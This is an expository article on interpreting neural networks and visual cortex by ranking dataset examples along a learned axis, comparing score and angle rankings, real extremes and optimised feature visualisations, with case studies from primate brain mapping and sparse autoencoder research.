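# Using the most extreme dataset examples along a learned axis as prototypes of a category

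## What it means to pick the most extreme examples along an axis

Picking the most extreme examples along an axis is a way to find out what a neural network, or a visual region of the brain, responds to. A researcher chooses a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, sorts many images or sentences by how far each one lies along that direction, and looks at the items at the ends. If the fifty highest photographs all show wheels, the researcher will probably conclude that the direction represents wheels, and may then use those photographs as prototypes of the category "wheel". The method needs no labels and works on nearly any network. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a widely used language model, cite its use on image networks as early as 2014.

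### Representations and axes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. Each unit produces a number, called its activation. The ordered list of a layer's activations is the network's representation, or embedding, of the input at that layer, and φ(x) denotes the representation of an item x. This representation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. For example, the 768 numbers that BERT produces for a sentence are its coordinates in a 768-dimensional space.

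The firing rates of a population of brain cells form a representation in the same sense as a network's activations do. Neuroscientists can also take the space from an artificial network. Yao, Wen and colleagues (2023) did this in *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, which used brain scans to map the temporal lobes of monkeys and humans. They took their space from AlexNet, an image classifier whose deeper units had predicted well how cells in that part of the monkey brain respond.

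Many networks produce more than one list per input. An image network may compute one for each patch of a picture, and a language model computes one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A researcher then ranks individual patches or tokens, and the surrounding picture or passage gives context to whoever looks at them.

An axis is a direction in this space, specified by a vector v. An item's score on the axis is the dot product of the item's vector and v, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

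s(x) = ⟨φ(x), v⟩ = φ₁(x)v₁ + φ₂(x)v₂ + … + φ_d(x)v_d

A given direction does not necessarily mean anything. Researchers who read meanings off directions rely on the linear representation hypothesis. As stated in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the score on that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The survey treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists concepts that networks encode in other ways.

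The simplest axis is a single unit. Its vector has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the score is just that unit's activation. Whether it makes sense to look at a single unit depends on the layer. In some layers a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives the individual units a special role. In others, such as the residual stream (the running total that a language model passes from layer to layer), no operation singles out individual coordinates, and Barez and colleagues note that a concept may lie along any direction. Even where units do have a special role, one can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, give the example of a unit that reacts to dogs, violins and oceans. A common explanation is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, but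 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that units also become polysemantic when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the unit axes.

Other axes come from the statistics of many representations at once. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A direction with high variance may not be meaningful, and real features need not be at right angles to each other. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. Yao and colleagues reduced AlexNet's representations of 200,000 photographs to 25 principal components, then rotated these to get 25 independent components. Both sets of axes therefore span the same space and account for the same 78%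 of the variance, but they point in different directions within it. In both methods the sign of an axis is arbitrary, so its low end deserves as much attention as its high end.

A classifier also provides axes. Its final layer has one weight vector for each class. An image's score on that vector, plus a constant, is the logit, which the network converts into a probability for the class. The constant is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Unlike a principal component, each of these axes already has a name, so its top examples can be used to check whether the name fits.

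Much recent work on language models uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each representation as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. An item's score on a feature is the dot product of its representation with a learned vector, plus an offset, with values below a threshold set to zero. Most items therefore score exactly zero, so the bottom of the axis is uninformative. Researchers also pick extreme examples along directions built from labelled data. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) mention the weights of a linear probe (a trained detector) and steering vectors, which people add to a model's internal state to push its output towards a concept.

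### The procedure

1. Choose a probe dataset, the collection of items to search. It need not be the data that the network trained on. Bağcı and colleagues remark that this choice fixes which concepts the search can turn up at all. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, is a common pick for image networks, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four sources.

2. Run every item through the network and compute s(x). When one text contains several tokens that activate the axis, a tool can keep the highest value, as the one in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does when it groups texts by activation.

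3. Sort the items and keep the top k, the k items with the highest scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at ten sentences per axis. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks every patch of its test photographs and keeps fifty. A larger k admits weaker activations and possibly a wider mix of concepts.

4. If the axis has a meaningful low end, keep the bottom k as well. For one of their components, Yao and colleagues found isolated objects at one end and crowded scenes at the other.

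5. Look for what the items share. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people annotate each set of ten sentences, and counted any common property as a pattern, from a repeated phrase to equal sentence length. The annotators did not know whether a set was top-scoring or random.

6. Name the axis after the shared property.

In step 3, "top k" means the k strongest inputs for one feature. The term has a different meaning in "top-k sparse autoencoder", which is a model that keeps the k strongest features for each input.

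Some studies modify this procedure. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), a method for finding units that have learned something unwanted, divides the dataset into equal blocks and takes the highest item from each. This shows what extremes tend to look like and depends less on the few highest items in the whole dataset. Before anyone looks at an image, the aircraft study ranks the features themselves by their mean activation over their own top fifty patches, and it inspects only the hundred strongest. Its gallery of named features, which includes landing gear and cockpit regions, is therefore drawn from the features that activate most strongly and is weak evidence about an average one.

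The sort in step 3 returns k items for any vector, even a random one, so a coherent list of examples is not by itself evidence that the axis matters to the network. A careful study also repeats the procedure on random axes for comparison (a random-direction control).

### Score and angle

A researcher can sort by the score, as above, or by the angle between an item's representation and the axis. The two rules can give opposite orders. Take the axis v = (1, 0) and three items in a two-dimensional space:

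| Item | Representation | Length | Score | Cosine of angle | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10) | 14.14 | 10 | 0.707 | 45° |
| B | (6, 1) | 6.08 | 6 | 0.986 | 9.5° |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0° |

Ranking by score gives A, B, C. Ranking by angle, smallest first, gives C, B, A. The reason is visible when one writes the dot product in its geometric form, where θ is the angle between the item and the axis:

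s(x) = ‖φ(x)‖ · ‖v‖ · cos θ

Because the length of v is the same for every item, the ranking depends only on each item's own length times its alignment with the axis. A long vector that points only roughly along the axis can therefore outscore a short one that points exactly along it. The angle does not depend on length. In an example from *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026), the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. Stretching the second to five times its length leaves the cosine unchanged but raises the dot product from 0.8 to 4.

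*Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a monograph on search algorithms, illustrates the score with a flat sheet at right angles to the axis that starts far out and moves in towards the origin. The first item it touches has the highest score. The angle can be pictured with a thin cone around the axis that slowly opens. The sheet reaches A first, while the cone reaches C first.

Sorting by score finds the items that have the most of whatever the axis measures, no matter what else they contain. A has as much of the second dimension as of the first, and it would also rank first by score on the axis (0, 1), so one item would illustrate both axes. Sorting by angle finds the items that contain the least of anything else, but an item at (0.01, 0) would tie with C for first place even though the network has barely responded to it. *Directional Statistics* gives the general advice that cosine suits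 cases where the pattern matters more than the scale, and that dropping length is a mistake when length carries information, for instance about confidence. When all representations have the same length, the two rules give the same ranking.

Researchers rank examples either by their dot product with the axis or by their angle to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the dot product, which they call the projection score. For each of their 25 components, Yao and colleagues take the 50 photographs with the smallest angle to the axis and the 50 with the largest. Only one photograph appears more than once among the 2,500, compared with about 15 expected from random draws. Ranking by angle makes repeats unlikely because an image within 45° of one axis cannot also be within 45° of another at right angles to it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues, working with language models, search for the passage containing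 the token with the highest cosine. In part of their evaluation, they first subtract the average representation from everything, because language-model representations share a large common component. Subtracting a constant from every item can change a ranking by angle considerably, but not a ranking by score, since all scores on a fixed axis shift equally.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses a compromise, multiplying the dot product by the cosine raised to a power n. The article uses this formula to generate images, but it works just as well for sorting. With n = 1, the three items keep the order A, B, C. With n = 2, their values are 5, 5.84 and 3, so B moves to the front. The pure angle order, C, B, A, appears only once n passes 50. No value of n is correct, so two studies that report the "top images" for the same axis may show different pictures only because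 they ranked the images differently.

### Naming an axis and representing a category

People who use extreme examples make one or both of two claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the extreme items show what the axis encodes. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), which derives candidate axes from how a network's outputs depend on its weights, claims only that looking at the top examples is in principle a way to give a direction a meaning without labels. The second claim is that the extreme items represent a category, so that a person who wants to see a typical dog or building, or an experimenter who needs a set of them, can use the highest-ranked items.

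Bykov and colleagues plotted the logit for "Siberian husky" in ResNet18, an image classifier, over the ImageNet validation photographs. The highest-scoring photograph belongs to a different class, "Dogsled". The logit rises very high when several dogs appear together, and the network also gives high scores to snowy scenes, which the researchers flag as a possible false cue. The photograph is excellent evidence for naming the axis, because it shows that the logit tracks something other than the breed in its label. Although the dogs in it may well be huskies, it is a poor example of the category, because nobody would pick a team in harness to show a stranger what a husky looks like.

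The top examples can also be good prototypes of a category and still mislead about what the unit responds to. Suppose a polysemantic unit responds most strongly to dogs and slightly less to violins. Its top ten might all be clear examples of dogs, but "dog detector" would still be the wrong name for the unit because it also responds to violins.

Yao and colleagues call their extreme photographs "representative" and tested whether they are. For each component, they subtracted the average position of the negative images from that of the positive ones. The difference pointed almost exactly along the axis, and it did so again when they used the images ranked just below the first fifty. This is good support for using the photographs to represent an axis, as the brain-scan experiment required, although images chosen for their small angle to an axis were likely to pass this test. The test doesn't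 show whether the dogs at one end of a component are typical dogs, which would require images to become better examples of the category all the way out along the axis.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a feature's role in a language model depends on both which inputs activate it and how its activation affects the output. Top examples provide evidence only about the inputs, so a name based on them may be incomplete.

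The four views below differ on which examples to show. Whether to show real, generated or evenly sampled examples is mostly a question of how to name an axis. The dispute over whether to show examples from the centre is about what represents a category.

- Real extremes: show the highest-scoring items of the dataset, since these are genuine inputs to which the network is known to respond strongly.
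- Optimised examples: generate an input that scores as high as possible (feature visualisation, when the input is an image), because, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) objects, real examples can show only what the dataset happens to cover.
- The whole range of scores: draw examples from every band of the distribution, as *DECODE* (2026) does when it splits a feature's activating texts into four bands by strength and takes five from each.
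- The centre of the category: take the average member, or the real item closest to it, as the prototype, on the ground that an extreme member is by definition an unusual one.

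## The case for real extreme examples as prototypes

The advantage of a dataset photograph over an image that a researcher constructs is that the photograph is the kind of input the network handles in practice. If it scores high on an axis, the score can't come from a pattern of pixels that no camera would record. This advantage holds only to the extent that the probe dataset resembles the system's ordinary inputs. ImageNet photographs resemble the ordinary inputs of a network trained on ImageNet, but it is less clear that they resemble what a laboratory monkey usually sees.

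Sorting also leaves little to adjust, because the only choices are the dataset, the ranking rule and k. Generating an image by optimisation usually requires a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the image from turning into noise, and the strength of that penalty affects how the image looks. Sorting also works on sentences, where optimisation is awkward because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a small amount.

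Advocates also hold that very high scores are the most reliable evidence of the property an axis encodes. An item can get a middling score because several irrelevant properties each add a little to the dot product. These small contributions rarely add up to a very high score, so an item with such a score probably has the property.

### Nine patches per unit

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) contains an early and influential gallery of real extremes. For each feature map (a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in an image), it shows the nine image patches from the ImageNet validation set that activated the map most strongly. An older method used optimisation to find the single best image for a unit. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this method needed careful initialisation and gave no information about the unit's invariances,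 meaning the changes to an image that leave the response intact. Differences among the nine real examples can provide that information. In the fifth layer, for instance, whole keyboards and dogs appear in widely varying poses, so pose evidently has little effect on those feature maps' responses.

For one feature map in the same layer, the nine patches seemed to have almost nothing in common. To find what had caused each activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, tracing the remaining one back to the pixels layer by layer. They found that the feature map responded to the grass in the background. The nine patches were correct examples, but a viewer who looked at the foreground objects could not have named what they shared. This mildly supports the objection that real examples mix the cause of a high score with whatever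 happens to accompany it.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across some photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest feature map. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that their reverse tracing had picked out. This result supports their reading of the patches in a way that showing more patches could not.

### Object space in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists use extreme examples to study inferotemporal cortex, the part of the temporal lobe in which cells respond to whole objects. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) used electrical stimulation to find a network of connected patches there, of unknown function. They then showed monkeys many objects and recorded the cells' responses. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the objects that activated the cells most strongly included spiders, helicopters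 and chairs. These all have thin protrusions, though they belong to no common category. Smooth, round things such as faces produced almost no activity.

Bao and colleagues passed 1,224 images (51 objects, each from 24 angles) through AlexNet and computed the principal components of a late layer called fc6. Judging by the images at the ends of each component, the first runs from stubby to spiky objects and the second from animate to inanimate ones. The two axes divide the space into quarters, and the monkey cortex contains a network of patches for each. The previously discovered face patches belong to the stubby animate quarter, and the body patches to the spiky animate one. Bao told Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson* that, to his knowledge, a deep network had never before correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain.

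The case for using extreme examples depends most on how single cells respond. A cell's firing rose in a nearly straight line as an object's position along the cell's preferred axis increased. When Bao and colleagues added curved terms to their model of the cells, those terms averaged only about 3% of the size of the linear terms. A cell that responds this way fires most for the objects at the far end of its axis, so those are the natural examples to show for it. If cells preferred an intermediate position, the extreme objects would be the wrong choice.

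Two further results give reason for caution in naming an axis after its extreme images. When Bao and colleagues recomputed the components from a different set of 1,593 images, the ends of the second component looked curved and rectilinear instead of animate and inanimate. Both the axis and the images had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. They also made artificial "fake objects" that fell into the four quarters of the space. Those in the face quarter didn't resemble real faces, yet the scans showed the same arrangement of four networks as before. Real photographs would have suggested the name "face" for that quarter, perhaps because few other real things combine the properties it represents.

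Other laboratories have adopted both the space and the practice of showing top images. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* places tree shrew cells in the same two-component space and, for several of them, prints the ten most preferred images beside the cell's recordings.

### Twenty-five axes and a prediction

Yao and colleagues extended the approach from two axes to 25 in the most thorough test of real extremes as experimental material. They began with 200 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and took the representations from fc7, the layer just before AlexNet's output. They chose independent components over principal components because, in a simulation, independent components gave estimates that depended less on which images were in the set. At the ends of some components, the fifty selected photographs share a category, such as dogs or buildings,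 while at others they share only a visual feature, such as roundness or stripes.

They calculated that the next fifty photographs at each end recover nearly the same axes in AlexNet's space. This doesn't show whether a brain would respond to those photographs as it would to the most extreme ones.

Three macaques and four people then viewed the photographs in a scanner. During each scan, 24-second blocks of images from one end of a component alternated with blocks from the other end, with each image shown for half a second. Each scan also included a block of the same fifty randomly chosen photographs. Yao and colleagues used the response to that block as a reference because signal strength varies between sessions. For each small square of the temporal lobe, they measured how much more strongly it responded to one end of each of the 25 components than to the other. Those 25 measurements define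 a direction in AlexNet's space, which is the square's preferred feature.

A simple calculation shows why extremes suit an experiment of this kind. Suppose that the response at some place in the brain is a multiple of the score plus noise:

r(x) = a · s(x) + noise

The difference between the average responses to two groups of images is then *a* times the gap between their average scores, while the noise in that difference depends on how many images each group contains. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 50 of 200,000 images lie on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.8 for images drawn at random from the upper half. Using the extremes widens the gap by a factor of 4.7, so an experimenter who used random images from the two halves would need about 22 times as many for the same precision. These figures are only an illustration, since Yao and colleagues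 selected images by angle, and independent components are deliberately chosen so that their scores don't follow a bell curve. Scanner time is scarce, so this is a strong practical argument for using extreme examples.

The map led to a testable prediction. Stripes of cortex that respond most strongly to animals run across a long groove in the monkey's temporal lobe, and the four networks of Bao and colleagues could not explain the gaps between the stripes. Yao and colleagues estimated the preferred feature of the gaps, re-sorted the 200,000 photographs by their angle to this new axis, and found objects with fine textures at the positive end. In a new scan, the textured photographs activated regions outside the animal stripes, as predicted. When the researchers then recorded single cells, 86 cells in one of the new regions responded more strongly as a group to the textured photographs, while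 56 cells in a comparison region responded more strongly to those from the other end of the axis.

A second prediction from the maps was that monkeys and people would respond in opposite ways along an axis that combined animals with fine detail. Images at one end showed animals in crowded surroundings, and those at the other showed isolated artificial objects. A separate experiment with three monkeys and eight people confirmed the difference.

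These experiments show that real extremes can represent an axis well enough to locate an unknown brain region. They don't show that the extremes work better than images with moderately high scores, because the scans included only the two ends and a random control. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this design assumes linear responses, and they suggest that later work sample several positions along one axis. The design could miss a brain region that responds most to the middle of an axis, because both ends would produce a weak response there and the difference between them would be close to zero.

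For the texture axis, Yao and colleagues also synthesised images, which activated the cells more strongly than the real photographs did, probably because they matched the axis more exactly. The experiment also gives little support for treating the extremes as prototypes of categories. ImageNet's category labels for the photographs explained the temporal lobe's preferences much less well than properties such as fine detail, animacy and spikiness did, so a component with dogs at one end is not necessarily a "dog" axis for the brain.

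### Pictures that match a profile

One can also estimate an axis from the brain and look for images that match it, rather than taking an axis from a network and looking for it in the brain. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, used 4.7 million judgements in which thousands of people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. A model of these choices describes each object with 66 numbers, for properties such as "animal-related" or "round". Contier and colleagues used these numbers to predict three people's brain responses to 8,740 images. The prediction weights gave each brain region a tuning profile over the 66 properties.

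They then ranked all 26,107 images in their database by the cosine between the image's numbers and the region's profile, and displayed the top eight for each region. The participants had seen only about a third of these images. The top images showed faces for regions that earlier work had linked to faces, body parts for a body region, and scenes for scene regions. For the earliest visual areas, they contained fine, colourful, repeating patterns. Since the answers were known in advance, these results are good evidence that the ranking finds suitable images.

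Contier and colleagues also applied the ranking to two areas chosen because only a few of the 66 properties drove them. The best matches were animal faces for one and sweet food for the other. The evidence for these two labels is weaker than for the texture region in monkeys, because the study used existing recordings and did not show the selected pictures in a new scan. Contier and colleagues write that the response to animal faces needs further study.

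Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave an image classifier, VGG-16, the same odd-one-out task. For any three images, they found the pair whose representations in the network had the largest dot product and counted the third image as the odd one out. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices over 24,102 images, and inspected each dimension by looking at the images with the highest values on it. Many looked easy to name, with labels such as food, technology, round or green. But the twelve people who supplied the labels saw a grid with the highest images in the first row and images from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles in the rows below, so the labels rest partly on weaker examples.

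Mahner and colleagues then paired the network's dimensions with similar human ones and searched for images that scored high on one and low on the other. The most representative images of the two "animal" dimensions looked alike, but the search showed that the network also gave high values to cages and mesh, and very low values to some pictures of animals. A dimension that seemed to stand for string also included other thin, curvy things. Heat maps and generated images had agreed with the original labels, so the mistake was not limited to real examples. The search exposed it by finding images whose scores didn't match the proposed name. Anyone with a labelled dataset can add a search like this after sorting images by score.

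### Whether the tail is cleaner

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that scores at the top of an axis are much better evidence of the concept it is named after than scores elsewhere, though the cages might suggest that high scores are poor evidence. The paper studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using datasets in which people had marked where each concept occurs. It scored single tokens (here including image patches) by the usual dot product.

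Most scores were uninformative. For a set of concepts in photographs of surfaces and materials, the scores of tokens unrelated to the concept formed a rough bell curve around zero. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to the concept scored above the 98th percentile of the unrelated ones. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that threshold. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, "animal" and "person" both scored fairly high over the same area, but only "animal" reached the extreme range.

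Goldberg and colleagues turned this into a detector that reports a concept as present if the highest token score in the input exceeds a threshold. They compared it with detectors that use the average score of all tokens or the score of a single token, which was either the last one, a random one, or a special token that summarises the input. They also compared it with simply asking the model. The table gives results for one model that handles both images and text. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real occurrences that the detector finds, and its maximum is 1.

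| Dataset | Type | F1, highest token | F1, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | images | 0.83 | 0.69 (asking the model) |
| OpenSurfaces | images | 0.57 | 0.51 (average of tokens) |
| Pascal | images | 0.82 | 0.71 (average of tokens) |
| PERSUADE | text | 0.64 | 0.55 (summary token) |
| El Capitan | text | 0.70 | 0.58 (summary token) |
| GoEmotions | text | 0.45 | 0.35 (summary token) |

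Using only the highest-scoring token could work best even if a much wider range of scores were reliable, so Goldberg and colleagues also varied the detection threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens belonging to the concept exceeded the threshold. Lowering it further included more of these tokens, but also unrelated ones that hurt detection more than the additional correct tokens helped.

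Their explanation involves attention, the operation by which each token in a transformer takes in information from the others. Consider an attention head (one of many such operations in a layer) that both looks for a concept and writes it. In a simplified model, the head changes the score of token i as follows:

s_i(new) = s_i + λ · Σ_j α_ij s_j, where α_ij is proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j)

The weights α_ij add up to 1 for each token i, and the positive constants λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept. A token with a high score therefore attends mostly to other tokens with high scores, and adds more to its own. For example, if eight of ten tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the scores after one step are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The lower gap grows from 1 to 1.27 and the upper gap from 1 to 1.39. Goldberg and colleagues prove that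 gaps near the top grow faster whenever the scores, weighted by attention, are skewed towards high values. The effect fades after many steps, because the strongest tokens all attend to the same extreme token and receive almost the same addition. In real models, the researchers found that disabling heads of this kind narrowed the gap between the top scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

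This is the best evidence that the tail carries the clearest signal, but it covers only part of what a person does with a list of top examples. Goldberg and colleagues knew the concept beforehand, set the threshold with labelled data, and showed that a token with a very high score probably belongs to that concept. Someone who inspects an unknown axis has to infer the concept from the high-scoring items, and may pick the wrong one out of several that fit. The reliable range, the top 5–10% of a concept's tokens, is also far wider than a typical selection, so the result does not show that the first ten items in a dataset are better examples than the next thousand.

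Sparse autoencoders are an exception. The detector remained competitive with their features, but it worked about equally well whether the threshold admitted a narrow or a broad range of scores. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that training these autoencoders already does the filtering by pushing most activations to zero. If so, the tail argument adds little for sparse autoencoder features, which are the axes people now most often interpret through top examples.

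### A current example from aircraft photographs

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* is a small 2026 study of this type. The classifier distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Each photograph yields 49 patches, and the autoencoder expresses the representation of each patch in terms of 8,192 features. The fifty patches that represent each feature are roughly the top 0.1% of the 49,000 or so in the test photographs.

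The feature names come from visual inspection, and several need qualification. One feature responds mainly to the covers of the wing-flap mechanism but sometimes to parts of the fuselage. Another responds mainly to rear landing gear, with some patches from around the engine, and all of its examples show Boeing 737s. A third is labeled "cockpit region of old warplanes", but 78% of its top fifty patches come from one family, the DHC-1. From those patches alone, it is hard to tell whether the feature represents a type of cockpit or one aircraft.

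After naming the features, the study therefore intervenes on eight selected ones. It blurs the patch that activated the feature and, separately, sets the feature to zero inside the network, then measures how far the classifier's score for the correct family falls. Blurring a random patch and switching off a random feature serve as controls. The interventions add evidence that the gallery can't provide, because a feature can have coherent top examples and still not affect the classification. But they use only the same fifty patches per feature, so they test its role where it is most active. It remains unknown whether the name still fits a patch that activates the feature weakly.

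## The case for generating the example by optimisation

Top photographs often share more than one property, as the old-warplane patches did. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit activated by a photograph of a bird on a tree branch. The photograph alone can't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. More photographs help only if some show one without the other, and birds often sit on branches.

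Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this by generating the example. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. If only the branch raises the score, the result should be a branch without a bird. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the advantage as separating what causes a behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause.

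Nguyen and colleagues report a case that closely matches the illustration. They generated images that led a captioning network to output "A bird is sitting on a branch", but the images showed branches and trees without birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and erased the bird with editing software. The caption still mentioned a bird. This result makes the case convincing because it confirmed, on a nearly natural image, what the synthetic images had only suggested. Sorting photographs by how strongly they produced this caption would probably have returned birds on branches and raised no suspicion.

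The other main argument is that the input that most activates a unit may not be in any dataset. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) began by considering keeping the dataset items that activated a unit most. They saw no clear way to decide how many to keep, how to combine them, or which part of each item mattered. They also saw no need to restrict the search to existing items, so they turned the search into an optimisation problem over all possible inputs.

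Optimisation also lets researchers study questions that no collection of photographs was built to answer. For example, they can generate an image that raises a classifier's score for "impala" and lowers its score for "hartebeest", a similar-looking antelope, to see how the classifier distinguishes the two.

### Climbing the gradient

The usual objective is

x* = argmax over x of [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

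where R(x) is the regulariser, which is large for unnatural-looking images, and λ sets its strength. The computer calculates the gradient ∇s(x), which lists how fast the score would change with each pixel, and takes a small step of size η uphill:

x ← x + η [ ∇s(x) − λ∇R(x) ]

The optimisation repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but changes the weights instead of the input.

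Even the earliest version had to limit the image's norm. The score of a first-layer unit is a dot product w·x between its weights and the pixels, so doubling every pixel value doubles the score and no maximum exists. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after each step to ρ, the average norm of the items in the dataset. Under this limit, the best input for a first-layer unit is ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the unit's own weights.

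No such formula exists for deeper units, and different starting points could lead to different images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit in small networks, some trained on handwritten digits and some on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and each pattern activated mainly the unit it was made for. One image therefore seemed to characterise a unit well, but this did not fully hold in larger networks, where a unit may respond to several different-looking things.

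When the axis is a class, the researcher must also choose between maximising the logit and maximising the probability. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit may raise the "impala" logit just as much, so it may not show what is distinctive about a hartebeest. Maximising the probability avoids this in principle, but the probability can also rise because the evidence for other classes falls. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the probability, which has a clearer statistical meaning and worked well in practice.

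### Why plain ascent gives noise

Without a regulariser, optimisation usually produces fine, high-frequency noise. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier labelled such an image "bell pepper", though no person would recognise a pepper in it. These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer.

A rough calculation shows how noise can produce a high score. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of average size 0.01. Changing each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would increase it by about 15. Gradient ascent finds all these small changes at once, while a photograph is extremely unlikely to contain such a pattern by chance.

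Olah and colleagues attribute part of the fine-grained noise in optimised images to the layers that shrink an image by skipping or pooling positions, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say the full explanation is unknown.

### Five remedies

The oldest remedy is a penalty R(x) on unnatural image statistics. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty is lower for smooth areas than for rapidly alternating pixels. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because these are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

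With random shifts and rotations, the computer moves, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step and calculates the gradient for the altered version. A noise pattern that works only at one exact alignment then gains nothing on average, while a beak still looks like a beak after moving five pixels. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

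The third remedy is to treat the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and optimise the strengths of those waves (the Fourier coefficients) instead of the pixels. In natural images the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues rescaled the coefficients to even out this difference, which makes coarse structure easier to change and fine noise slower to build up. The rescaling changes the direction of steepest ascent but doesn't rule out any image. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different images.

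*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* combines Fourier coefficients with random transformations in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four networks produced red-and-black spotted patterns for "ladybug". The smallest network filled the image with several ladybugs, while the transformer produced a more diffuse image. The paper also describes MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each Fourier wave at its value in natural images and optimises only the waves' positions.

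A generative prior imposes much more structure. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator network, G, trained to turn a list of 4,096 numbers, h, into a realistic image. They then search for the h that maximises s(G(h)) − λR(h), so the result is always an image that G can produce. These images have natural colours and coherent objects, but a viewer can no longer be sure which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

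Nguyen and colleagues tested this for colour by training a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped. The generated images showed the swapped colours, even though the generator had learned from normal photographs. This is reassuring about colour, but less so about whole objects, where a generator has more opportunity to complete a familiar scene. They also observe that the generated images look much like the nine real photographs with the highest activations.

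Finally, a diversity term helps because one image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. The computer optimises several images together and penalises similarity between them, for example in their textures. For one unit, optimising without this term produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with edges curving the other way, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Dataset photographs broadly confirmed this, and included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

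This example weakens the claim that optimisation isolates the cause. The eyes were not needed for a high score, yet they appeared in the single optimised image, just as the bird might appear in a photograph of a branch. The diversity term can also introduce errors, because rewarding difference sometimes adds unrelated details. Olah and colleagues mention eyes as one such detail.

### Evolving images for living neurons

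Nobody has the equations that connect an image's pixels to a living neuron's firing, so a computer can't calculate the gradient of the neuron's response, but it can still search by trial and error. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a method that combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful candidates. They tested it extensively on units of artificial networks, where they could run far more trials than with an animal.

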